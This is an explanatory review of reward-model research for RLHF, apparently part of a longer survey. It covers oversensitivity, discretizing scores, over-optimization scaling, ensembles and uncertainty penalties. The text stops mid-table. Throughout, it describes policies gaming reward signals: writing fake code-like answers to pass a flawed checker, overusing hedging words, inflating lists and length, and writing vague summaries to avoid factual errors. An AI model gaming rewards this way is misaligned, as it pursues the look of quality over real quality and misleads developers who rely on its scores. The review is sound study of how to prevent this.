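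Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, show what can happen outside those limits by training models on arithmetic problems with a checker that contained deliberate errors. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the models learned to write code-like text with an invented result, and accuracy fell almost to zero. They found that this collapse can happen even if the checker accepts very few wrong answers at the start. When the checker instead accepted any answer containing "Certainly", the models mostly kept their correct reasoning and added the word, so accuracy stopped improving but didn't collapse. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format only delayed learning, because the models could switch to another format.

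## Score differences between equally good responses

Many prompts have several equally good answers. If a reward model scores them differently, training pushes the policy toward some and away from others without improving quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this fault oversensitivity. Most reward-model benchmarks can't detect it, because one response in every test pair is better than the other.

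Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several right answers because the tournament has singles and doubles champions. These are some of the scores from an early Skywork reward model and from ArmoRM:

| Answer | Title won | Skywork V1 | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 | 0.084 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 | 0.048 |
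| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 | 0.042 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 | 0.031 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 | 0.032 |
| Jack Sock | None (wrong answer) | −18.8 | 0.035 |
| Martina Hingis | None (wrong answer) | −21.9 | 0.031 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won the same title as partners, but the Skywork model scores them 6.5 points apart. It scores Djokovic 18 points above Farah, and Farah slightly below Sock, a wrong answer.

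Suppose a policy samples the answers Djokovic, Strýcová, Cabal and Farah. Their average Skywork score is −9.4, so their advantages are about 8.1, 7.7, −6.0 and −9.9. The update makes Cabal and Farah less likely, even though all four answers are correct.

### Discriminative ability and specificity

Viswanathan and colleagues replace accuracy with two measures. Let $u$ be the true quality of a response, in whole-number grades, so that equally good responses have the same grade. Let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance, the largest score gap that still counts as a tie. For two responses $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

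$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{discriminative ability:}\quad & P\big(r(a)>r(b)+\epsilon\;\big|\;u(a)>u(b)\big)\\
\text{specificity:}\quad & P\big(|r(a)-r(b)|\le\epsilon\;\big|\;u(a)=u(b)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Discriminative ability is the chance that a better response gets a higher score, and specificity is the chance that equally good responses get equal scores. Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. With a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model's discriminative ability on the Wimbledon answers is 83% and its specificity is 25%. For ArmoRM, with a tolerance of 0.008, the figures are 58% and 19%.

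If accuracy counts a tie between equally good responses as correct, it is a weighted average of the two measures at a tolerance of zero:

$$
\text{accuracy}=P(u(a)=u(b))\cdot\text{specificity}+P(u(a)\ne u(b))\cdot\text{discriminative ability}
$$

Suppose a reward model has a discriminative ability of 95% and never gives two responses exactly the same score. On a benchmark without equally good pairs, its accuracy is 95%. If 40% of a policy's pairs are equally good, the model gets all of those wrong, so its accuracy across all the policy's pairs is 0.6 × 95%, or 57%.

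### How a perfect ranking can still separate equals

A continuous score can rank every better response above every worse one and still give different scores to every pair of equally good responses. Viswanathan and colleagues show this with a simple model in which the score is the quality grade times a step size $s$, plus a deviation of at most $s/2$ in either direction. With a step of 1, wrong answers (grade 0) score between −0.5 and 0.5, and right answers (grade 1) score between 0.5 and 1.5. Every right answer outscores every wrong one, but two right answers can differ by up to 1 point, and they differ by a third of a point on average if the deviations are evenly spread.

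The deviation depends on features of the response, such as its wording, rather than varying randomly each time the response is scored. A policy can therefore learn to produce the features that raise the deviation.

A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. With evenly spread deviations and a tolerance of $\epsilon$ steps, specificity is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$, and discriminative ability between neighboring grades is $1-\epsilon^2/2$. A tolerance of 0.1 gives 19% specificity and 99.5% discriminative ability, while a tolerance of two thirds gives 89% and 78%. The average of the two measures never exceeds 5/6. But if there are only two grades, replacing every score above 0.5 with 1 and every other score with 0 makes both measures perfect.

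This replacement, called discretization, reduces discriminative ability when the scores of right and wrong answers overlap. Suppose the deviations are normally distributed with a standard deviation of half a step. The raw score then orders 92% of unequal pairs correctly and 8% incorrectly. With a cutoff at the midpoint, 71% are ordered correctly, 27% are tied and 2.5% are ordered incorrectly. Specificity rises from zero to 73%. Most of the lost discriminative ability turns into ties, which give the policy no signal rather than a wrong one.

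### Grouping responses by score

In practice nobody knows where the cutoffs belong, and they may differ from prompt to prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore group the responses that the policy samples for each prompt, without retraining the reward model:

1. The reward model scores each response four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the network's internal values. The spread of these scores serves as an estimate of the model's uncertainty.
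2. For each pair of responses, a formula based on the normal distribution gives the probability that their scores differ by less than a chosen distance $\Delta$.
3. A clustering algorithm merges responses into groups, as long as that probability exceeds a threshold $p^*$ for every pair within a group.
4. The groups are ranked by average score, and each response gets its group's rank as its reward: 1, 2, 3 and so on.

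For the Skywork models, the researchers set $\Delta$ to 10 points and $p^*$ to 0.8. Suppose a policy gives the six Wimbledon answers other than Hingis, and each score has an uncertainty of 2 points. Two responses can then share a group if their scores are less than about 7.6 points apart. Djokovic, Strýcová and Hsieh form one group and get a reward of 2. Cabal, Farah and Sock form another and get 1. The method removes the spurious gaps among the first three, but it can't fix scores that put two correct answers close to a wrong one.

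Grouping can also enlarge a gap. With the same settings, scores of 0, 5 and 11 become 1, 1 and 2, so a gap of 5 disappears while a gap of 6 becomes a full step in reward. The integer rewards don't reflect how far apart the groups are.

The distance $\Delta$ seems to matter more than the dropout. In the Wimbledon example, the groups would be the same even with no uncertainty. When the researchers varied the number of dropout scores from 3 to 12 for one Skywork model, the results hardly changed. At the standard setting, that test gives an average of 70.9% for discriminative ability and specificity, while the main results give 74.9%, so something else about the setup probably differed. The researchers didn't compare their method with merging scores that lie within a fixed distance.

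### Results on the Ties questions

RewardBench 2 includes a set of 102 questions, called Ties, that have many right answers. One asks for a color of the rainbow. Malik and colleagues score a reward model on two conditions for each question:

- Every right answer must outscore every wrong one. This counts for 60%.
- The gap between the lowest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one must exceed the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. This counts for 40%.

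The second condition is meant to ensure that training pushes harder toward correctness than toward particular correct answers. A reward model can meet it and still prefer red to green, as long as the preference is small enough. Ties makes up a sixth of the benchmark's average. The reward model with the highest average, from Skywork, scored 81.2% on Ties, while two language-model judges scored just over 90%.

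Viswanathan and colleagues measured discriminative ability and specificity on the same questions. They rescaled the scores for each question and set the tolerance at 10% of their spread, the value that suited the raw scores best in most cases. Each cell shows the raw score's result followed by the result after grouping:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Average of the two | Standard Ties score |
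|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% | 70.8% → 74.9% | 80.2% → 69.8% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% | 71.7% → 73.2% | 71.4% → 56.7% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% | 69.2% → 80.6% | 67.7% → 45.1% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% | 64.4% → 70.7% | 49.4% → 43.7% |

All four reward models rank right answers above wrong ones well, but they also treat the responses in more than half of the equally good pairs as different in quality. ArmoRM has the lowest specificity. Experiments by Razin and colleagues and by Shang and colleagues used it as the gold reward, so a policy that learned ArmoRM's arbitrary preferences would have counted as better.

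In every case, grouping improves the average of the two measures but lowers the standard Ties score. The standard score is strict, since a single tie between a right and a wrong answer fails the first condition. For GRM, the share of questions that met this condition fell from 83.3% to 35.3%.

Whether grouping improves accuracy depends on how often a policy writes equally good responses. For GRM, grouping lowers discriminative ability by 14.4 points and raises specificity by 37.1 points. Accuracy is a weighted average of the two, so it rises if more than 28% of the policy's response pairs are equally good. The threshold is about the same for Skywork V2 and ArmoRM, and 15% for Skywork V1. A policy that usually answers correctly would exceed these thresholds on simple factual questions, but perhaps not on essays, where two responses are seldom exactly equal in quality.

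The specificity figures also count all wrong answers as equally bad. A reward model that scores "pink" above "brick" as a color of the rainbow gets a lower specificity figure, although many people would share that preference.

### A planted preference for hedging

To see whether policies exploit such gaps, the researchers planted a harmless-looking preference in two reward models. They sampled responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prompts with precise instructions and built two kinds of comparison. In the first, both responses had the same style, but only the preferred one followed the instructions. In the second, both responses were equally correct, and the preferred one used words such as "possibly" and "maybe". The second kind made up 10% of the training data for one reward model and 20% for the other.

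With the 20% model, the policy first got better at following instructions and then got worse, while its hedging kept increasing. It eventually answered a riddle with a response full of "possibly". The decline was milder with the 10% model. Grouping the scores largely preserved instruction following with both models and reduced the hedging without eliminating it. Clipping the most extreme scores, a simpler fix, worked well with the 10% model but made things much worse with the 20% model.

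A fifth of the data can have such a large effect because the labels for hedging were unanimous, and unanimous labels produce a wide score gap even when the difference between the responses is unimportant.

The experiment's setup favors grouping in one respect, because most of the training data concerned correctness and the hedging preference was a smaller part of the score. Grouping would not remove a spurious gap much wider than $\Delta$. Dropout wouldn't help either, since a reward model can be consistently wrong about hedging and so show little uncertainty.

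Preferences like this can go unnoticed in ordinary training because quality doesn't drop at first. OpenAI notes that its models' goblin habit didn't show up as a falling evaluation score or a spike in a training metric.

### Training with four reward models

In the most realistic test, Viswanathan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them from ordinary chatbot conversations. They used the four reward models in the table above, with and without grouping, at two KL penalty strengths, with three runs per setting. They then tested the policies on following precise instructions (IFEval), grade-school math (GSM8K) and competition math (MATH).

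This produced 24 comparisons. Grouping was better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of them, and never significantly worse. If grouping made no difference, chance would produce perhaps one to four such improvements, so the overall benefit is probably real. But the 24 comparisons aren't independent, because each trained policy was scored on all three tests.

"Never significantly worse" doesn't rule out a large drop in the average score. With Skywork V2 and the stronger KL penalty, the average MATH score fell from 51.6% to 33.4% with grouping, but the difference wasn't significant because the standard deviation was 28.3 points. One of the three runs had failed, with the policy answering the example questions in the prompt instead of the actual one. Some policies trained on raw scores failed in the same way, and the researchers report that such failures were rarer with grouping.

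Grouping helped partly by reducing the damage from training. With GRM and the weaker KL penalty, the policy's MATH score fell from 47.2% before training to 39.5% with raw scores and to 45.9% with grouping.

Grouping made training take about 15% longer. The researchers tested only one starting policy and one algorithm, and they note that grouping could slow learning and lower a policy's peak ability. Their three tests also have definite right answers, which suits a method that sorts responses into a few grades. They don't measure whether grouping makes a policy worse at writing, where small differences in quality may be all that is left to learn.

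### How preferences among equals reduce variety

Score gaps between equally good answers also make a policy's answers more alike. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that the optimal policy under a KL penalty keeps the starting policy's probability ratio between two answers only if their scores are equal. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, a gap of a third of a point between two right answers shifts that ratio by a factor of nearly 800 toward the higher-scoring one.

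A reward model may score equally good responses differently because its labelers preferred more typical wording. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset that raters had judged equally correct. Raters tended to give higher helpfulness ratings to the response with more typical wording, as measured by its probability under a language model. Equally correct responses may still differ in clarity, so some of this preference could reflect real differences in quality.

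Suppose a reward model scores a response by adding $\alpha$ times its log probability under the starting policy to its true quality. The optimal policy then raises the starting probability ratio between two equally good responses to the power $1+\alpha/\beta$. If the starting policy tells one coffee joke three times as often as an equally funny one, the ratio stays at 3 without the bias, rises to 9 when $\alpha = \beta$, and rises to 729 when $\alpha = 5\beta$.

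Equal scores can at best preserve the starting policy's variety, because a good answer that starts out rare stays rare relative to other good answers. To increase variety, GX-Chen and colleagues deliberately give rare good answers higher rewards. With $\beta$ at 0.05, an extra 0.115 points offsets an answer being ten times rarer than another. These score gaps between equally good answers are useful because they serve a chosen goal.

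Even equal scores may not preserve variety in real training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the KL penalty is weak and the language model can't represent the ideal distribution exactly, training tends toward a policy that repeats a single valid answer.

### Adding noise to coarse rewards

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding a small random number to each reward when rewards have only a few possible values, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This looks like the opposite of grouping. With the noise, even a group whose responses are all right or all wrong produces an update.

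In their main experiments the noise was at most 0.05 in either direction, or followed a normal distribution with the same spread. These are the accuracies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters:

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO with normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 84.9% | 89.1% | 90.8% |
| MATH | 39.0% | 48.0% | 52.6% |
| Geometry3K | 40.4% | 43.1% | 44.7% |

Training with noise gave higher accuracy after 1,000 steps than ordinary GRPO did after 9,000. The method also helped Llama and Mistral models. Noise ten times larger made the results worse, presumably because it hid the difference between right and wrong answers.

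Razin and colleagues' theorem that low reward variance slows training can't explain the faster learning, although Wei and colleagues cite it as the explanation. The theorem is about exact gradients, and noise that doesn't depend on the response leaves the exact gradient unchanged. Random updates might help the policy try different responses, but the experiments don't isolate the cause.

Random score differences between equally good responses do little lasting harm because their direction varies from one update to the next. Suppose each of 1,000 updates pushes a policy toward or away from hedging by 0.05 units. The pushes mostly cancel if their direction is random, leaving a total of about 1.6 units, but they add up to 50 if the reward model scores hedging higher every time. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds a similar difference for graders that mark answers right or wrong. Errors slow learning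 if the grader is better than chance, but a grader that is wrong more often than right teaches the policy wrong answers.

Wei and colleagues added noise to a reward model's continuous scores and found no noticeable effect on learning speed or final performance. The scores already differed within almost every group, so those groups produced updates without the noise. *ReDit* adds random differences to coarse rewards, while *Discretizing Reward Models* removes consistent but spurious differences from fine-grained scores, so the two approaches are compatible.

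### When finer scores help

Reward variance can be split into a part that follows quality and a part that doesn't:

$$
\mathrm{Var}(r)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid u]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(r\mid u)\big]
$$

Some of the variation in a reward model's scores comes from differences between the average scores of better and worse responses, and the rest comes from differences among equally good ones. Viswanathan and colleagues argue that the first kind helps training and the second harms it, so high total variation doesn't make a reward model effective for training.

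The balance shifts as a policy improves. In their simple model with a step of 1 and evenly spread deviations, the first part is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of right answers, and the second is always 1/12:

| Share of right answers | Variance that follows quality | Variance among equals | Share of variance that is spurious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 | 0.083 | 25% |
| 90% | 0.090 | 0.083 | 48% |
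| 99% | 0.010 | 0.083 | 89% |

So the same reward model can guide the policy well early in training and poorly later. This fits the hedging experiment, where the policy improved before it declined. GRPO makes the late stage worse because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies these score differences.

The calculation assumes that all correct answers are equally good. If some are explained more clearly and the reward model scores them higher, part of the 1/12 reflects quality, and grouping would discard that part. Neither the scores nor the dropout estimates show whether a score difference reflects quality. Viswanathan and colleagues chose $\Delta$ and $p^*$ using only 13 handwritten prompts, for which they had marked the equally good answers themselves.

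A developer could test whether small score gaps reflect quality by showing people many pairs of responses that grouping would treat as equal. If people choose the higher-scoring response about half the time, the gaps are mostly unrelated to quality and grouping loses little. A rate of 55% would mean the gaps contain a weak but real signal.

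## How far a policy can be optimized before real quality falls

The policy that learned to hedge improved before it got worse. Gao and colleagues found the same pattern when they optimized a policy against proxy reward models of many sizes. The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, leveled off and then fell. How far a policy can be optimized before the gold score falls depends on the reward model, its training data and the optimization method.

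### The curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters in two ways, by best-of-N sampling and by PPO without a KL penalty. They plotted the gold score against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and found that two simple formulas fit the results:

$$
R_{\text{best-of-}N}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)
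$$

$R$ is the average gain in gold score, measured in standard deviations of that score. The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the gains shrink and turn into losses. Here $\beta$ is a fitted number, not the KL coefficient of the earlier sections. Each method and reward model has its own pair of coefficients.

The researchers chose these formulas by trying several and keeping the ones that fit best, not by deriving them from theory. However, the best-of-N formula, chosen from data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, accurately predicted the results with up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

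The paper shows its coefficients only in graphs, so the following example uses made-up values for best-of-N, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$:

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve's slope, $\alpha-2\beta d$, is zero at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)=2.5$, where the gain peaks at $\alpha^2/(4\beta)=1.25$. More than half this gain comes from the first four samples, and going from 1,400 samples to 60,000 makes the answers slightly worse. Halving $\beta$ would double the peak gain and move the peak to a KL divergence of 25, which best-of-N could reach only with about 200 billion samples.

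The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, with a gain of $\beta d$. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.4$, the peak is at a KL divergence of 20 and the gain is 1.8.

A KL limit that is safe for best-of-N sampling doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning, or vice versa. In the experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both to improve the policy and to over-optimize it. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning peaked at a higher gold score.

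These smooth curves are averages over many prompts, and the results on a single prompt jump around. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge" from 10 samples, with a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples it picked an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and from 30,000 an answer about potholes (0.55). Even the gold model, the standard of quality in this experiment, has obvious faults, since it scored the pothole answer higher than the sponge.

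### Reward-model size, data and policy size

Larger proxies delayed the decline. As the number of parameters grew, $\beta$ fell smoothly for both methods, while $\alpha$ hardly changed for reinforcement learning. Gao and colleagues could therefore predict the peak gold score from a proxy's size.

More comparisons also helped, but the trend was less regular. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve the gold score, while training on four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

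Policy size had little effect on how far a policy could be optimized before its gold score fell. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimization, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The researchers compared only these two sizes.

Results from Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) suggest that larger policies may reach peak quality in fewer training steps. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, they trained Qwen3 policies to write stories, using generative judges that picked the better of two new responses at every step. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. Two smaller policies were still near their best when the measurements ended at about step 460. These results don't contradict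 Gao and colleagues, because they measure optimization in training steps rather than KL divergence.

Raychev and colleagues also found that using a judge larger than the policy produced a better policy. They rated policies on the Elo scale, with a 32-billion-parameter model as the gold judge. A 4-billion-parameter policy averaged 1,467 over its five best checkpoints when its judge was the same size, and 1,630 when its judge had 14 billion parameters. Both judges gave verdicts without reasoning. The difference corresponds to the second policy winning about 72% of comparisons with the first.

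### Why quality lags behind the score and then falls

Random error in the proxy explains why the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score, but not why the gold score falls. If the error is independent of quality, and both are normally distributed with equal variance, the gold score rises by half a point on average for each one-point rise in the proxy score, however high the proxy score gets.

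Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping. They link such failures to $\beta$, and failures from random error in the proxy to $\alpha$. This division is an interpretation, since the experiment measured only their combined effect. It is consistent with the finding that larger proxies have a smaller $\beta$, because they may generalize better to unfamiliar text.

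### How much improvement a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had no formula for the effect of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one. If a developer has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most $K$, the attainable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$
\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}
$$

Whichever is smaller, the information in the data or the freedom to change the policy, limits the gain.

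They prove this for a simple model. Each possible response has a gold reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any given prompt. No policy can then gain more than $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\log(1+2pM)\}}$. The proof combines two limits:

- **The KL budget.** A policy that knows nothing about quality gets rewards from the normal distribution. Raising the average of that distribution by $\Delta$ takes a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so a budget of $K$ allows a gain of at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.
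- **The data.** $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The policy knows nothing about the others, so it can't beat the best of those $2pM$. The best of $n$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean.

A policy can come close to this limit. With $M$ comparisons, a developer can compare every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and rank them completely. Picking the best relevant response gives a gain of the same form, with $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$ in place of $\log(1+2pM)$. Since the logarithm of a square root is half the original logarithm, the guaranteed gain is smaller than the limit by a factor of only about $\sqrt2$ when $M$ is large. Noisy labels don't change the growth rate, because each response appears in many comparisons and the errors average out.

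The theorem limits how high the gold reward can peak, but it doesn't explain why the reward then declines. The proof uses an ideal proxy that scores each response by its expected gold reward given the data. Optimizing harder against such a proxy never reduces the expected gold reward, which levels off. Over-optimization happens because real proxies give some responses higher scores than the data justify.

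The researchers suggest setting the KL budget in proportion to $\log(pM)$, but this rule is very loose in practice. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=1$, optimization could stop being useful at a KL anywhere from 6.7 to 13.3, or about 2,100 to 1.6 million samples for best-of-N. Nobody knows the right value of $p$ for a real language model either.

### Testing the formula

To test the effect of $M$, the researchers trained Qwen3 proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on labels from their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot dataset and built 300 response pairs for each. The training sets ranged from 600 comparisons to all 300,000.

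They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they found the N at which best-of-N gave the highest gold reward. They also tested an idealized form of KL-regularized training, which reweights the same responses by their proxy scores.

The table shows how well four formulas fit the peak gold reward, for four of the ten combinations of proxy, labels and method. Each number is an R-squared, the share of variation that the formula explains:

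| Proxy | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | Exact | Reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Across all ten combinations, the proposed formula, $\sqrt{\log M}$, fit with an R-squared of 0.95 to 0.99. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$, but they hardly distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$, which fits the smallest proxy equally well and does slightly better when the labels are noisy. For the two larger proxies with exact labels, statistical tests favored $\sqrt{\log M}$.

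The difference is hard to see because the two curves have almost the same shape in this range. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the square root of log M differs from a straight line in log M by at most about 4% of its total rise. Each fit also uses only ten training-set sizes.

Either formula implies steeply diminishing returns. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the square root of log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Raising it by the same amount again would take about 1.2 billion comparisons.

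The researchers enlarged the training set by adding prompts, not comparisons per prompt. The smallest set covers two prompts and the largest 1,000, so part of the improvement may come from a greater variety of prompts. The proof also doesn't apply directly to the experiment, because every test response was new, and in the model the data provide no information about responses outside the comparisons. The real proxies must have generalized from one prompt to another, which the model represents only through $p$.

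The experiment used no human labels and trained no policy. Its noisy labels differed from the exact ones in 33.6% of cases, but these errors were random. People also make consistent errors, which more comparisons don't remove. A trained policy can also produce responses that the starting policy would almost never write, and the 8,192 samples wouldn't include them. The formula may therefore be too optimistic about ordinary RLHF. The work on data curation suggests that improving the labels could help where collecting more of them would not.

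### Combining several reward models

One way to postpone the decline is to use several reward models and distrust responses on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. They tried combining the five scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

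The made-up scores below show how each rule works:

| Response | Scores from five reward models | Average | Lowest | Average − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Off-topic answer | 3.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| Mediocre answer written as a list | 1.5, 1.6, 1.4, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.4 | 1.50 |

The first reward model greatly overrates the off-topic answer. Averaging still ranks that answer above the good one, but the other two rules rank it well below. None of the three rules corrects the list's inflated score, because all five models overrate it.

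Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and reversed a random 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. With up to 12,500 samples per prompt, using the ensemble's lowest score or penalizing variance did not lead to over-optimization, but averaging the scores did when labels were noisy. For reward models with 44 million parameters, without label noise, the ensembles' final gold score was about 30% higher than a single model's. With label noise, it was about 75% higher.

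Under PPO, the ensembles alone reduced over-optimization but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which constrained the policy so much that the final gold score was clearly lower.

That drawback is typical of relying on the KL penalty alone. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty acted like early stopping. It kept the policy from moving past the peak but didn't improve the gold score at any given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on their settings. The penalty applies equally to changes that improve the answers and changes that exploit the reward model. An ensemble can treat the two differently if its members give conflicting scores to the exploitative changes.

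### Errors that all members share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested ensembles on human preference data in *Helping or Herding?* and reached a less favorable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. The reward models' accuracy on ordinary test data varied by only about a percentage point. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

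Reward models that shared their pretraining agreed more, including on their mistakes, so ensembles with varied pretraining were more useful. In a summarization task, best-of-N selection using such an ensemble's average score beat the starting policy in 90% of comparisons. The win rate was 87.3% with an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning, and averaged 85.3% with a single reward model.

The researchers first had to make scores comparable across reward models. Adding a constant to all scores for a prompt doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, so two models can agree completely on how responses compare while one scores every response 5 points higher. Such offsets would make the lowest score and the variance across models meaningless. To prevent this, the researchers added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

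Even the ensembles with varied pretraining didn't stop policies from exploiting errors that all members shared. In a dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the training data were lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly half of the policy's answers were lists. In the summarization task, the policy trained against the ensemble wrote summaries twice as long as before. When the reward was factual accuracy, policies learned to write short, vague summaries with fewer numbers, so there was less to get wrong.

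Eisenstein and colleagues explain that reward model ensembles measure uncertainty well for borderline cases but often underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models may extend the same pattern and make the same error. Optimization pushes the policy into those regions.

The two studies' results probably differ because of their labels. Coste and colleagues added errors at random, so all five models had no consistent error to learn. Human labels contain consistent preferences that every model trained on them can pick up. Eisenstein and colleagues also used two evaluators, and the one that hadn't been trained on the same preference data revealed more reward hacking, probably because it didn't share the ensemble's biases.

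Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) uses one shared network with a separate final layer for each member, and takes the lowest score. Other methods give each member its own small set of additional weights (LoRA), or average the weights of several reward models into one. According to the overview in *UMM-RM* (2025), LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than separate final layers in an earlier comparison. This fits Eisenstein and colleagues' results, since members that share more of their network are less likely to give different scores. Ensembles that use fewer resources may therefore lose some of the diversity that makes them useful.

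### Penalties for uncertainty

Subtracting the variance lowers the score of a doubtful response. Another option is to leave the score alone and make it harder for the policy to move toward that response. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, multiply the KL term for each response by the variance of its reward:

$$
r(x,y)-\sigma^2(x,y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}
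$$

If the variance of a response's reward estimate is 4 instead of 1, the penalty for making that response more probable by a given factor is four times as large. The policy can still change freely where the reward estimates are reliable.

In one test, researchers trained ten identical two-billion-parameter reward models on the same data and used the average and variance of their scores to train GPT-2. They trained 80 policies with this method and 80 with ordinary PPO, then scored the results with a larger reward model. The share of policies that ended up worse than the starting policy was 5% with the new method and 29% with ordinary PPO. The average reward was 0.34 with the new method and 0.31 with ordinary PPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

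The method therefore made a bad outcome less likely without making the typical outcome better. This helps a developer who can afford only one training run. In six further tests with Mistral and Qwen models, the share of bad outcomes also fell, from 36% to 7% in one case but only from 48% to 41% in another. In those tests, a language model gave a range of plausible scores for each response, and the researchers treated the middle of that range as the true reward, so the tests can't detect errors in the language model's scoring.

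Any such penalty depends on the uncertainty estimate. If all ten reward models overrate lists, the variance is small and the policy can move toward lists with almost no penalty. Each additional reward model also takes memory and processing time. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore looks for an estimate that works with a single trained reward model.

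### Asking a stronger judge

Penalizing responses when the reward model is uncertain makes the policy avoid them, though some may be excellent. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) instead send the uncertain cases to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that judges more accurately but takes much longer.

Their reward model takes two responses at once and estimates the gap between their scores, so any arbitrary constant added to both cancels. The model also estimates how far a pair lies from its training data, the kind of measure Eisenstein and colleagues found missing in ensembles. If that distance exceeds a threshold, DeepSeek-R1 picks the better response or declares a tie. A response's advantage is an average of these gaps, so training can combine gaps from the reward model and DeepSeek-R1.

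The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 6,766 pairs and tested this routing on RM-Bench:

| Pairs sent to DeepSeek-R1 | Chosen by uncertainty | Chosen at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0% | 68.0% |
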